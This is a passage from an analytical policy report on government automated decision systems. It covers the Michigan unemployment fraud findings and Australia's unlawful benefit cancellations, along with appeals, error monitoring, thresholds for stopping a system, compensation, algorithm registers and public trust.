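The tenant now needs to reach someone who can open her file. When people called Michigan's collections unit with questions about an appeal, staff told them to hang up and call another number, because the agency didn't transfer calls between its toll-free lines. The Dutch bill would require decisions to include contact details. The government explains in its notes that after a fully automated decision, people must be able to reach a knowledgeable official with access to the file.

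She also needs enough time to ask for a review. Teddy Broe, another claimant in Michigan, missed his deadline because the notices went to an online account he had stopped using. The agency took his tax refunds and at first rejected his appeal as late, but later decided in his favour. Michigan accepted late appeals if there was a good reason, but its notices didn't mention this. A policy should start the appeal period when the agency has good grounds to think the letter arrived, and the letter should include instructions for requesting more time. The agency also needs a deadline for completing the review, which could otherwise take longer than her landlord will wait for the rent.

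The reviewer must be able to change the result and consider facts that the software ignored, as New Zealand's welfare ministry allows. Landau and colleagues give the example of a benefit that depends on "medical necessity". The software may check five criteria, but the law doesn't limit a patient to those five, so she must be free to prove necessity in another way.

Sometimes the rule itself causes the problem. The Dutch bill would let agencies depart even from a strict statutory rule if applying it would have a disproportionate result and a different decision could still achieve what the legislators intended. Such a power might have helped the New Zealand pensioners whose winter payments stopped, which the government had never intended.

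A tenant still has to pay rent while waiting for a review. In December 2014, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910. He protested on time, but the agency seized his tax refund the following June, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). In September 2015 the agency accepted that he had been entitled to his unemployment benefits all along, and it later gave the money back.

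A policy should require the agency to keep paying a benefit if the person challenges the decision promptly, and to stop collecting a disputed debt until the review ends. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that people must get a hearing before the government ends their welfare payments.

Some people might challenge decisions just to go on being paid, and the cost of this would depend mostly on how fast the agency reviews them. If the supplement is $200 a week, an unfounded challenge costs $600 when a review takes three weeks and $5,200 when it takes six months.

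### What appeals leave uncorrected

A review process helps only the people who use it. In 2017 Michigan finished checking the unemployment fraud findings it had made between October 2013 and August 2015. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports that appeals had resolved 4,955 cases and that nobody had appealed another 62,784. About 7% of these cases were therefore appealed.

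Most of the findings that people hadn't appealed were also wrong. The table compares them with the results of appeals. The 8% figure comes from a state audit described in FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016).

| Cases | Result |
|---|---|
| Fraud findings by computer, not appealed (40,195) | The agency reversed 85% |
| Fraud cases that the computer passed to an investigator, not appealed (22,589) | The agency reversed 44% |
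| Findings of misrepresentation that went to a judge | Judges upheld 8% |
| All kinds of agency decision that went to a judge, year to September 2016 | Judges reversed or changed 41% |

In total, the agency reversed about 44,000 findings against people who had never appealed, so treating their silence as acceptance would have been a serious mistake.

Sources including Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) often quote a higher figure of 93%. It comes from the first batch of 22,427 cases, of which 20,965 were not fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The 85% figure is the better estimate because it covers every automated finding that nobody had appealed.

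In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't meant to cheat, so neither figure is a count of people who owed nothing. Where the agency had averaged someone's wages, it reversed the finding unless the employer supplied weekly figures, so some reversals show only that the agency couldn't prove its case. Whether someone meant to cheat still matters a great deal, because the penalty for fraud can be four times the debt.

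People who appeal aren't a random sample. Landau and colleagues point out that people on low incomes often can't afford a lawyer, and that appealing takes paperwork and time away from work or caregiving. Those who persist may have unusually strong evidence or more help. An agency therefore can't work out its overall error rate from its appeals.

Better reviewers can fix few additional mistakes when most people don't appeal. Suppose software wrongly stops 1,000 people's payments, 7% of them appeal, and reviewers correct 90% of those cases. That fixes 63 mistakes and leaves 937. Perfect reviewers would fix only seven more. A clearer letter could help more. If it raised the appeal rate to 20%, the original reviewers would fix 180 mistakes, though 820 people would still be left with the wrong decision.

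A remedy can also come too late to undo the damage. Cahoo and Mendyk both filed for bankruptcy, and the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency went to court to keep their debts from being wiped out. Michigan began refunding more than $20.8 million in 2017, after a federal lawsuit had led it to suspend collection and review its findings. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) announced the lawsuit's settlement, which also made the end of automated fraud findings binding.

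Compensation took longer. Bauserman sued in September 2015, and in July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled four to three that people could seek damages for this kind of breach of their constitutional rights. The State of Michigan (2022) then agreed to pay $20 million. But an earlier ruling had limited the claim to people who first lost money on or after 9 March 2015, about 17 months after MiDAS began, which excluded many of the people it had harmed earliest.

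Other claimants did worse in federal court. In 2023, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit held in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* that two of the agency's supervisors were immune. The four remaining claimants had received notices and a chance to appeal before they lost any money, and no earlier case had clearly established that such notices were inadequate. The court didn't decide whether the notices were constitutional. An agency could read this as permission to send unhelpful notices, which is a good reason for its own policy to require more than a court might.

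### What appeals can find

Defenders of review can reply that it catches mistakes no test would have found. MiDAS could have passed a test of whether it followed the agency's instructions and still made mistakes, because the instructions were wrong. A claimant who sends in her weekly payslips exposes that kind of mistake at once. This is why Landau and colleagues value challenges as a way to discover errors that affect many people.

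This is a strong argument, but it works only if the agency records why each challenge succeeded and looks for other cases with the same problem. Michigan eventually did this. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the agency had reversed 6,872 findings partway through its review of the cases in which staff had some involvement. Quarterly averaging accounted for 72% of the reversals, or nearly 5,000. In another 15%, officials only had to contact the person and get information they hadn't had before.

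The agency should then correct the other cases without waiting for people to appeal. Otherwise, if 70 of the 1,000 people affected by a mistake appeal, 70 officials could each correct one case without realising there are 930 more. The Dutch bill would give agencies more room to fix obvious errors on their own initiative, which PONT Data&Privacy thinks would be useful after a software fault or a bad data link.

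## Monitoring, correction and stopping the system

Appeals reveal only the mistakes that people challenge, often months later. To find other mistakes, an agency has to keep checking its decisions after the system launches. It should also decide before launch what result would make it stop the system.

### Figures that can mislead

Most agencies could collect these five figures fairly easily, but each can look reassuring while people are losing money they are entitled to.

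| Figure | What a good result can hide | A useful second check |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate in a random sample | The checkers apply the same wrong rule as the software | A lawyer compares the rule with the Act |
| Error rate for each group | The sample contains very few people from a small group | Sample each group separately |
| Override rate | Staff approve results without reading the files | Plant cases with known answers |
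| Successful appeals | Most people with a wrong decision never appeal | Recheck decisions that nobody challenged |
| Complaints | People don't know that anything is wrong, or whom to tell | Log questions from staff and advice groups too |

If officials review 1,000 proposed payment suspensions and reject 20, the override rate is 2%. The rate is the same whether the software made 20 mistakes and the officials caught them all, or it made 200 and they caught only 20. In the second case, 180 people wrongly lose their payments.

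High rejection rates are ambiguous too. In Australia, contracted employment service providers report job seekers who miss compulsory tasks, and officials at Services Australia, which pays benefits, investigate the most serious reports. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) records that officials rejected 27% of 18,170 such reports after talking to the job seeker. People made these reports, but the same problem arises when software does. Medical conditions explained 21% of the rejections, and confusion about the requirement another 21%. An agency that recorded only the overall rate wouldn't know whether to retrain the providers or rewrite the letters to job seekers.

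The number of complaints depends partly on how easy it is to complain. When people complained to Services Australia about a provider, its standard reply was that it couldn't assist and that they might wish to contact the relevant organisation, and some of them presumably gave up.

### What a clean sample proves

If an agency picks 300 decisions at random, has experienced staff decide them again, and finds no errors, the system could still be making thousands of mistakes.

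If a share *p* of all decisions is wrong, each decision in the sample has a probability of 1 − *p* of being right. The probability that all 300 are right is therefore (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 300 times, or (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. For two possible error rates, this gives:

- If 1% of decisions are wrong, 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05, so the sample would be clean about 5% of the time.
- If 0.5% are wrong, 0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.22, so the sample would be clean about 22% of the time and contain at least one error about 78% of the time.

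Statisticians conventionally rule out an error rate if it would produce a sample with no errors less than 5% of the time. By that standard, an agency that checks 300 decisions and finds no errors can rule out error rates above about 1%, but not lower ones. A 1% error rate would mean 10,000 wrong decisions in a million. A 0.5% rate would mean 5,000, and more than one in five samples of 300 would include none of them.

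There is a shortcut for other sample sizes: divide 3 by the number of decisions checked.

| Decisions checked, with no errors | Highest error rate still plausible | Wrong decisions in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

Small groups need their own samples. If a minority makes up 5% of applicants, a random sample of 300 will include about 15 of its members. Even if all 15 decisions are right, the group's error rate could be as high as 18%.

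An agency should sample adverse decisions separately, and at a higher rate than approvals, because a random sample can miss rare outcomes. If one decision in 1,000 cancels a payment, a random sample of 300 decisions has a 74% chance of containing no cancellations.

The arithmetic also assumes that the people checking the sample know the right answer. In Australia, they didn't.

### How Australia cancelled benefits unlawfully

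Job seekers in Australia have to complete tasks such as applying for jobs and attending appointments in return for their benefits. Since 2018 the Targeted Compliance Framework has set out the penalties for those who don't. People who repeatedly failed to complete their tasks entered a "penalty zone". After a third failure there without a reasonable excuse, they lost their benefit, went without payment for four weeks and had to apply again.

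Until April 2022 the Act stated that the government "must" cancel the payment in these circumstances. An official at Services Australia decided whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If the official recorded that the person did not have one, the computer system cancelled the payment automatically.

Australia's Parliament then changed "must" to "may", the reverse of the change New Zealand's Parliament had made, which suited software. Officials now also had to consider whether cancelling was appropriate, for example when someone had missed a morning appointment but turned up later the same day. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the system kept applying the old law because nobody had updated it, and the officials didn't consider the new question either.

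Between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024, the government made 985 unlawful cancellations, affecting 964 people. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected, compared with an average of 16% of people using the employment service.

In each of these cases, an official decided only whether there was an excuse, and nobody made the decision that Parliament had just added. An agency could still easily have described the process as human decision-making, because an official took part.

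The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), which runs the framework, thought the amendment only brought the law into line with existing practice. Its policy staff assumed that its lawyers knew about the automation, while the lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood the amendment. In April 2021 Services Australia asked what removing "must" would mean and said it was "critically important" to discuss this. After a meeting, DEWR repeated that it didn't intend to change any process. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found no sign that Services Australia raised the matter again.

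Both agencies had quality checks. DEWR tested its software against its own business rules, but the Ombudsman couldn't establish that it ever checked the software against the law. Services Australia looked for decisions that the legislation didn't support, but it assumed the automatic cancellations were lawful, so its staff could probably have checked all 985 of them without finding a problem.

Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising DEWR on something else. DEWR took almost six weeks to request formal advice and received a draft in March 2024. Its secretary, the department's most senior official, paused the cancellations on 4 July. The Ombudsman wasn't sure that DEWR should have stopped the cancellations in September 2023, but concluded that by March it knew enough to act. At the average rate of about 36 cancellations a month, more than 100 people probably lost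 their payments between the draft advice and the pause.

DEWR didn't announce the pause at the time, and it didn't brief the Ombudsman's office until November. Seven months after the cancellations stopped, a Services Australia letter dated February 2025 still warned job seekers that they could lose their payments for another failure.

DEWR later paused other penalties, including one with a separate fault. People whose payments had been suspended were supposed to have four weeks to get back in touch, but the system counted from the wrong notice and generally gave them two days too few. This fault may have affected far more people. The Commonwealth Ombudsman cites a Guardian analysis that put the number of illegal cancellations above 300,000.

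In December 2025 the government announced A$44 million for repairs to the system, compensation and, above all, human decision-makers, according to The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026). Cancellations for failing to get back in touch within four weeks and suspensions for refusing work restarted on 26 October 2026. DEWR expects the rest of the framework, including the cancellations that the Ombudsman first investigated, to resume in early 2027.

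### Rechecking after every change

A policy should require a new legal check whenever the law changes. To do this, the agency needs a list that links each automated outcome to the section of the Act it is based on. When a bill amends one of those sections, a lawyer should compare the new wording with what the software and staff do, and sign the result before the amendment takes effect. The New South Wales Ombudsman's guidance for the state's agencies, *What to consider when introducing or reviewing automated decision-making (ADM) systems*, recommends using lawyers who didn't help design the system.

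The check should apply even if the agency intends no change to its processes, because DEWR was misled by that same intention. DEWR and Services Australia now have an agreement on who does what when legislation changes, which should help, but only if it makes someone responsible for examining the system itself.

Agencies also need to check software changes. DEWR found two faults that had kept 1,165 job seekers in the penalty zone too long. Its repairs caused a third fault, which led to 99 wrong penalties for 73 people.

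A full legal audit after every minor update would be expensive. An agency could instead keep a few hundred past cases with known answers, including unusual ones, and run them through each new version before release. Lawyers would need to review the new version only if an answer differed or if the update changed a rule that can affect the outcome.

### When to stop

An agency should set its stopping thresholds before launch, because it is tempting to explain away bad results afterwards. For example, an agency that can tolerate 0.5% of suspensions being wrong, but not 2%, might check 300 suspensions each month and stop suspending people automatically if four or more are wrong.

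If the true error rate is 2%, this rule has about an 85% chance of stopping the system in the first month. If the rate is 0.5%, it will cause a needless pause about once every 15 months. An agency that finds these pauses too frequent can check more cases, but raising the limit without checking more cases would let more bad systems continue.

Doubts about legality need a different threshold, because no sample can show that an unlawful method is acceptable. The policy could require a pause within five working days of written advice, even in draft, that an adverse decision is probably unlawful. Under that rule, DEWR would have stopped in March 2024, assuming the draft was that clear. Some pauses would turn out to be unnecessary, but losing some savings for a few weeks would harm the agency less than losing a month's income harms someone whose payment is wrongfully cancelled.

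The policy should also name the person who can suspend the system, and a deputy. The risk-holder is a good choice, and shouldn't need the business owner's permission to suspend it. The power to suspend isn't enough without a deadline for using it. DEWR's secretary already had the power to pause cancellations, but had no such deadline.

Restarting a system should be harder than stopping it. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* (August 2026), DEWR's secretary, Simon Duggan, made the October restart conditional on successful testing, better guidance for decision-makers and additional safeguards. A policy could also require someone outside the project to confirm that the conditions are met.

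### Who does the work while the system is off

DEWR could stop cancelling benefits without much preparation because job seekers just kept being paid. More than two years later, it still isn't ready to resume the original cancellations with proper human decisions. It told the Ombudsman that it was holding the cancellations back manually, which suggests that the system had no simple way to turn them off.

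Stopping a system that grants benefits is much harder. Suppose software decides 2,000 claims a week, and an official would need half an hour for each. Deciding them all by hand would take 1,000 hours a week, or about 27 full-time staff. If the agency has only ten people who know how to decide claims, they can decide 750 a week, and the backlog grows by 1,250 every week.

An agency therefore needs a fallback for each outcome. For suspensions, it can keep paying people. For new claims, it needs trained staff it can call on quickly, or the authority to make provisional payments until someone can decide each claim properly.

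Staff also lose skills they don't use. The NSW Ombudsman suggests regularly setting aside a random sample of cases for people to decide independently of the system. This is mainly a way to check the software, but it would also keep officials in practice.

Canada expects contingency plans only for systems at its two highest impact levels. The hypothetical rent supplement system was rated Level II, so it wouldn't need one, even though it had no manual alternative. An agency should require a fallback for any system that people depend on for their income, whatever its impact level.

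### Outside reviewers and what they found

Canada requires expert reviews of systems at Level II and above before they launch. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, the department commissions reviewers who normally have at least five years' relevant experience. They check the answers in the impact assessment, the data, the tests for bias and the plans for letting people challenge decisions. At Level IV, they must produce at least two independent reports.

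The department must publish the review, or a plain-language summary, before it switches the system on. It doesn't have to publish its response, so the public may learn that a reviewer found a fault but not whether anyone fixed it. The department also chooses the reviewer and may pay them. Reviewers have to declare conflicts of interest, and the Government of Canada cautions that two departments reviewing each other's systems could look biased.

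Peer review before launch would not have prevented the Australian cancellations, because the system matched the wording of the Act on this point in 2018 and the law changed four years later. A periodic audit could also easily have missed them. The cancellations lasted 27 months, so an agency that reviewed compliance every three years, the minimum in New Zealand's Standard, might not have checked until they were over.

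The consulting firm Deloitte finished a review of the Australian system in June 2025 and could not give assurance about the integrity or appropriateness of the system's decisions. It found that the system had become increasingly unstable, that its logic didn't match the policy or the intention of the law, and that it risked producing unlawful outcomes. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) accepted that its checks were fragmented between its legal, policy and operational teams.

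That review also left out Services Australia's systems and the decisions people made under the framework, according to DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to the independent assurance review* (2025). Yet the unlawful cancellations arose from the interaction between DEWR's software and Services Australia's officials. An auditor should follow a sample of cases from the first missed appointment to the final letter, across every agency and contractor involved.

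One audit of a troubled system shows that an agency can run several kinds of quality check for years without testing whether its decisions are lawful. It is not enough to judge how well agencies comply in general.

Parliament had tried to prevent this. The Act that changed "must" to "may" also required DEWR's secretary to make a Digital Protections Framework, covering matters such as fairness, bias and transparency. Parliament set no deadline for the framework, and more than three years later the secretary still hadn't made it. DEWR consulted on a draft in September 2026 and hopes to bring it into force in 2027, with a published monitoring register that it will update every year (DEWR's *Digital Protections Framework and Section 40Y Guidelines*). An agency's own policy should set a deadline for every check the agency promises.

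### Finding and repaying everyone

An agency should plan how to repay people before anything goes wrong, and the Ombudsman's *Better Practice Guide* recommends such a remediation plan for decisions that could seriously harm people. In practice, this means logging which version of each rule the agency applied in each case, so that it can list the people affected by a fault. Otherwise it may have to search through individual files, as New Zealand's ministry did.

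DEWR knew whom it had affected but did not write to them about compensation until June 2025, 11 months after the pause. It decided to compensate only those who would have kept their payments if an official had considered their circumstances properly. By 1 December 2025, it had recommended about $936,000 for 651 people, and 604 of them had received their money.

There is a case for this approach, since an official might lawfully have cancelled some of the payments anyway. But nobody can now know what an official would have decided in 2022, and that uncertainty is the government's fault. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found the process unfair because people who disagreed had to find evidence from years earlier and make a separate claim for further losses such as late fees.

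Judging every case didn't save much money either. The average recommended payment was about $1,440, so paying the other 313 people the same amount would have cost roughly $450,000, less whatever DEWR would have saved in staff time.

In October 2026, the department started inviting people affected by the other groups of cancellations to claim compensation. Under DEWR's *Compensation for cancellation of income support payments under the Targeted Compliance Framework*, a written statement is usually enough evidence for the lost benefit, and further financial losses of up to $250 need very little proof. But people still have to apply, and many may not, just as most people in Michigan never appealed.

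A better clause would require the agency to work out the missed payments from its own records and pay them without an application. The agency could leave someone out only if it could show that they had lost nothing, for example because they had already started a well-paid job. People could also claim for late fees, debts or illness. The agency should set a date for finishing, report how many people it hasn't reached, and keep looking for them.

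## Publication and public confidence

Australia's employment department paused its unlawful benefit cancellations in July 2024 without announcing the pause, so job seekers couldn't know that the department had found a fault. Stats NZ's 2018 claim about organisational accountability depends on people seeing what an accountable agency does, thinking better of the agency for it, and being right to do so.

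Many agencies are only partly accountable. New Zealand's welfare ministry, for example, defended the loss of pensioners' winter payments for three months, but later published a review of its mistakes and paid the arrears.

### What Australian agencies publish

In October 2025 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) searched the websites of 23 federal agencies that had legal authority to automate decisions. It wanted to see whether the public could find out through fairly simple searches that an agency was automating decisions.

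| What the agency's published information contained | Agencies |
|---|---|
| A statement that it automates decisions | 4 |
| A mention of automated decisions, without confirming that it makes any | 9 |
| No mention | 10 |

None of the 23 agencies had published a policy or guidelines on automated decisions. One referred to a governance policy, but the OAIC couldn't find it on the agency's website. Four agencies disclosed that they used automation: the tax office, Services Australia, and the departments for veterans and health. They gave lists or examples of where they used it, but none clearly explained how they used it.

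Some of the 19 agencies that didn't disclose automated decision-making may have had none to disclose, since an agency may never use its authority to automate. The OAIC didn't ask agencies whether they had used it, and looked instead for outside evidence, such as news articles. Its summary counts two agencies that were probably automating decisions without disclosing it, although its agency-by-agency results show outside evidence for three. The share of automating agencies that told the public was 57% if only those three and the four that disclosed it were automating decisions, and 17% if all 23 were.

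One regulator stated on its website that it did not use AI in compliance or decision-making without human oversight. The OAIC found from other documents that the regulator's online portal calculated fees automatically. The regulator's statement could still be true, because a fee calculator isn't usually AI, but a reader would probably have concluded that people made all the decisions.

The OAIC recommended that agencies publish four things:

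1. The law that lets them automate decisions, and whether they use it.
2. The types of automation they use, from simple calculators to machine learning.
3. A list of the decisions they automate, with examples that people can easily understand.
4. Any policies on when and how they use automation to make decisions and recommendations.

The fourth recommendation would let outsiders compare an agency's policy with its practice. Without a published policy, a tenant whose rent supplement has stopped can complain that the decision was wrong, but she can't point out that the department had promised an official would make it.

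Australian law arguably requires much of this already. Agencies must publish their "operational information", meaning the rules and practices they use to make decisions affecting the public. If an agency hasn't published a rule, it mustn't apply that rule to someone's disadvantage if she could lawfully have avoided the disadvantage had she known about the rule. A tenant might be able to rely on this protection if her department stopped her payments under an unpublished rule because she hadn't responded for 14 days.

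The OAIC concedes that its guidelines didn't mention automated decisions, which may partly explain the poor results. When it announced the report, it promised to start consulting on new guidelines in 2026.

Since February 2025, most federal agencies have also had to publish a statement about their use of AI. Many of these statements are hard to find or uninformative, according to *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026), from ADM+S, an Australian research centre.

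Services Australia had one of the better web pages on automation, with technical information on the three broad types it used. But a page like that couldn't have warned job seekers about the unlawful cancellations, because the agency's own checkers assumed the cancellations were lawful. Agencies can disclose only the faults they know about, so outsiders need enough detail to check the rules against the law themselves.

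### Registers in Canada and Britain

Some governments publish a central register of the systems their agencies use. Canada launched one in November 2025, covering more than 400 systems at 42 institutions, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025).

*Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries. Most of the federal government's more than 200 departments and agencies don't appear, though some may have nothing to list. About 86% of the systems are for government staff, and 44% were still in development. Almost a quarter of the entries don't specify what data the system uses.

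Das and colleagues found very little about the people who work with these systems. For example, one tool at the border agency ranks possible matches and flags high-risk travellers and goods. It draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system in the register. A traveller can learn that the tool exists, but its entry contains almost nothing about how officers review the flags, so she can't tell whether an officer weighed a flag or simply followed it.

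The register also does not list Chinook, at least under that name, a much-criticised tool for processing visas and permits. Das and colleagues cite a separate count of 303 automated tools, only 4% of which had a publicly available government assessment.

In its *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment* (2025), the Government of Canada promised a more detailed AI register, covering how each model was trained and what measures were in place for quality assurance, accountability and bias. The government marked the commitment complete in December 2025 because the target for that stage was only a basic version using existing information. In *Canada's proposed AI Register*, the law professor Teresa Scassa calls the result "a pretty rough set of data" meant to start a conversation. The government also describes it as an early version that it will replace after consultation, so it would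 be unfair to judge it as a finished product.

Britain's records contain more detail. Since February 2024, central government departments have had to publish a record of each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or deals with the public directly. They had published 59 records by May 2025, according to the UK government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). By April 2026 there were 125, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site.

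The UK government met its target of publishing records for every relevant tool that departments had identified by March 2025. The target excluded public bodies attached to departments, tools adopted later, and tools that departments had failed to identify. The government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* also allows departments to withhold details that might harm law enforcement or help people game a process.

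Nobody outside the department checks the records, and a department faces no formal penalty for an incomplete or missing one. Records can therefore stay incomplete or go out of date, as *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) shows. In 2022 two English police forces published a record of a tool for predicting domestic abuse. They listed 46 risk factors and promised an impact assessment before the tool went into use. By 2025 they still hadn't added the assessment or mentioned in the record that they had put the tool on hold. Pi and colleagues learned about the hold from another source.

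The Netherlands has had similar trouble. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) summarises research that found more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing, and only 5% of entries included an assessment of fundamental rights. It also found that registering a system made officials consider whether it was justified and what its legal basis was. A register might therefore make an agency more accountable even if the public never reads it.

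### Who reads the records

Most people probably won't read what agencies publish about their algorithms. In 2021 British researchers spent more than five hours with 36 members of the public over three weeks. They found that awareness of government algorithms was low and that most participants weren't thinking about the subject, according to the UK government's *Engaging with the public about algorithmic transparency in the public sector* (2021). Participants in BritainThinks' *Complete transparency, complete simplicity* wanted the information to be easy to understand and available to people without internet access, which is reasonable but doesn't show that anyone would read it.

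Journalists, advice groups and regulators are more likely than claimants to read published records of government systems. Pi and colleagues report that campaigners have used British records to investigate such systems. But Peljto and colleagues describe research in which Dutch regulators and watchdogs found the Dutch register of limited use. An agency could serve both specialists and claimants by publishing detailed rules and test results and putting the few facts a claimant needs in the decision letter.

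Public confidence depends heavily on intermediaries such as journalists. If journalists read agencies' published records and report only a scandal, most people will hear about the scandal but not about an agency that quietly publishes good results.

### What changes people's trust

In an experiment reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) asked 1,198 people in Britain to read short descriptions of how the government handles tax, welfare and bail. In some descriptions, officials did the work. Others had AI doing it and emphasised the benefits, either alone or with a paragraph about one risk. After each description, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the government and how much they felt they were losing control over its decisions.

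| Description | Trust in government | Feeling of losing control |
|---|---|---|
| Officials do the work | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI does it, with benefits | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| The same, but government comes to depend on AI | Below 3.21 | 5.43 |
| The same, but decisions are hard to challenge | Below 3.21 | 5.36 |
| The same, but decisions are hard to understand | Below 3.21 | 5.43 |

Reading about the benefits of AI raised trust by half a point but made people feel they had less control. When people also read about any of the risks, trust fell below its level for work done by officials, and between 66% and 71% of them wanted the government to use less AI.

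The government did not change during the experiment, so the changes in trust came from a few paragraphs of text. The experiment shows that trust falls when people hear that decisions are hard to challenge. It does not show that adding an appeal right would raise trust, because people might barely notice a right they already expected to have.

There is more direct evidence that explanations help. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes research in which people thought decisions were fairer if they got clear reasons specific to their case, whether an official or a machine had decided. Such reasons also greatly reduced the gap in perceived fairness between officials' and machines' decisions. The paper also cites a study in which being able to contest a decision made the procedure seem fairer, while human oversight had no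 detectable effect.

Other studies of human involvement have conflicting results. In experiments on policing, school admissions and placing refugees, people rated decisions fairest when officials were heavily involved and used a machine's prediction, and least fair when a machine decided alone. But in a study of China's COVID-19 health codes, people who were confident they posed no risk were less likely to call a quarantine decision reasonable if officials had taken part. They may have suspected the officials of bending the rules, or expected better from a person than from a program.

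Aljuneidi, Heuten and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Automation and Discretion*, tested this with a public-service kiosk that researchers secretly operated, varying the stakes and how people and AI shared the decision. According to a summary in OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, the measurements showed no significant effects, although participants said in interviews that they valued meaningful human involvement. With only 43 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. It is still a warning that people may say they value a safeguard without rating the decision any differently when they get it.

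Differences between tasks probably explain some of this disagreement. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, reports that people judge human and algorithmic decisions similarly for mechanical tasks such as scheduling, but think algorithms are less fair at tasks such as hiring. By analogy, people might accept software that checks a tenant's age but object to software that assesses her hardship. The review also notes that research on citizens' views of algorithmic fairness has come almost entirely from Western democracies.

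Participants in these experiments were never told that a named official was responsible for the results or that an outside body had checked them. These arrangements are the closest to what Stats NZ meant by organisational accountability. Someone who gets a clear explanation and a chance to respond may think the decision is fair without knowing anything about the organisation that made it.

### Trust after a scandal

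National surveys aren't well suited to measuring whether the accountability failures in Robodebt damaged public confidence. The scheme raised debts against roughly 450,000 people, or about 2% of Australian adults. If half of them had stopped trusting government services and nobody else had changed their mind, national trust would have fallen by about one percentage point. A typical survey of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points, so it probably wouldn't detect a fall that small. News coverage could have affected many more people, but that effect is hard to separate from the effect of an election or rising prices in a survey.

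The OAIC cites an official 2025 Australian report in which people whose trust in public services had risen often mentioned greater transparency and communication. This gives Stats NZ's claim some support, but it relies on people knowing why their trust rose. It also leaves out people whose trust fell, some of whom may have learned about the same agencies through Robodebt.

Stats NZ reported in September 2024 that trust in key institutions had declined, four years after New Zealand agencies began signing the Algorithm Charter. This is hard to interpret because the Charter could have slowed the decline or made no difference.

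An older case shows that safeguards don't always reassure people. *Unified Guidance Is All You Need* (Bocacao, 2026) describes the Wanganui Computer, a database that New Zealand launched about fifty years ago to combine records from the police, courts, prisons and transport. A 1976 law let people see their records and challenge mistakes, and created a Privacy Commissioner to handle their requests. Many people still saw the computer as a symbol of state control, and an activist tried to destroy it with a homemade bomb.

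One attack doesn't show what most people thought. Distrust of the government was also widespread at the time, but it is probably part of the explanation, since people who already distrust a government may reasonably wonder whether it will honour the safeguards it announces.

### Confidence and trustworthiness

*Moving in parallel* (Lala, Erwin and Gluckman, 2026), a commentary on data and AI in New Zealand's government, distinguishes trust, a judgement that citizens make, from trustworthiness, a quality of the institution. An agency is trustworthy if it is honest, competent and reliable, whatever people think of it.

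An agency can gain public confidence without deserving it. If a department adds an officer who only clicks "confirm" on automated decisions, a tenant may believe that someone has checked her case carefully, which gives her less reason to appeal.

A published policy can mislead in the same way, because agencies that decide badly can write one almost as easily as agencies that decide well. Suppose that half of all agencies decide well, and that 80% of those agencies and 60% of the rest publish a policy. Among agencies with a policy, 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.6), or 57%, decide well. Learning that an agency has a policy should therefore raise a person's confidence that it decides well only from 50% to 57%.

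Now suppose an independent auditor passes 90% of the good agencies and 20% of the bad ones. Of the agencies that pass, 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.2), or 82%, decide well. The audit deserves much more weight because a good agency is 4.5 times as likely as a bad one to pass, but only 1.3 times as likely to publish a policy. These invented figures show why evidence should count for more if a bad agency would struggle to produce it. Error rates that outsiders can check and records of corrected mistakes are better evidence than a statement of principles.

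Honest agencies may look worse than careless ones. If one department checks 300 suspensions a month and publishes the four mistakes it finds, while another checks none and has no mistakes to publish, people who see only the number of mistakes will trust the wrong department. Agencies should therefore publish how many decisions they checked and how they chose them, along with the mistakes they found.

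### Whether confidence should be the aim

Governments often treat public confidence as a goal. Britain, for example, publishes transparency records partly to increase public trust in algorithmic tools. Confidence has practical value because, as Lala and colleagues point out, governments rely on people to give them accurate information and use digital services. A tenant who distrusts a government department may not send it the payslip that would have prevented a wrong decision.

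An agency that wants public confidence, however, has a reason to stay quiet about its faults. In the British experiment, people trusted the government most when they read only about the benefits, so an agency that judged its publications by their effect on trust might well leave out the risks.

Alternatively, public confidence can be a by-product of agencies behaving well. Bocacao wants trustworthiness to be the aim of New Zealand's guidance, and Lala and colleagues write that governments "cannot simply declare themselves trustworthy". But good conduct earns little confidence if the public cannot see it, and people have reason to doubt what an agency says about itself. Lala and colleagues argue that a system in which agencies design, assess and audit their own safeguards is "not defensible" if the goal is to keep public acceptance.

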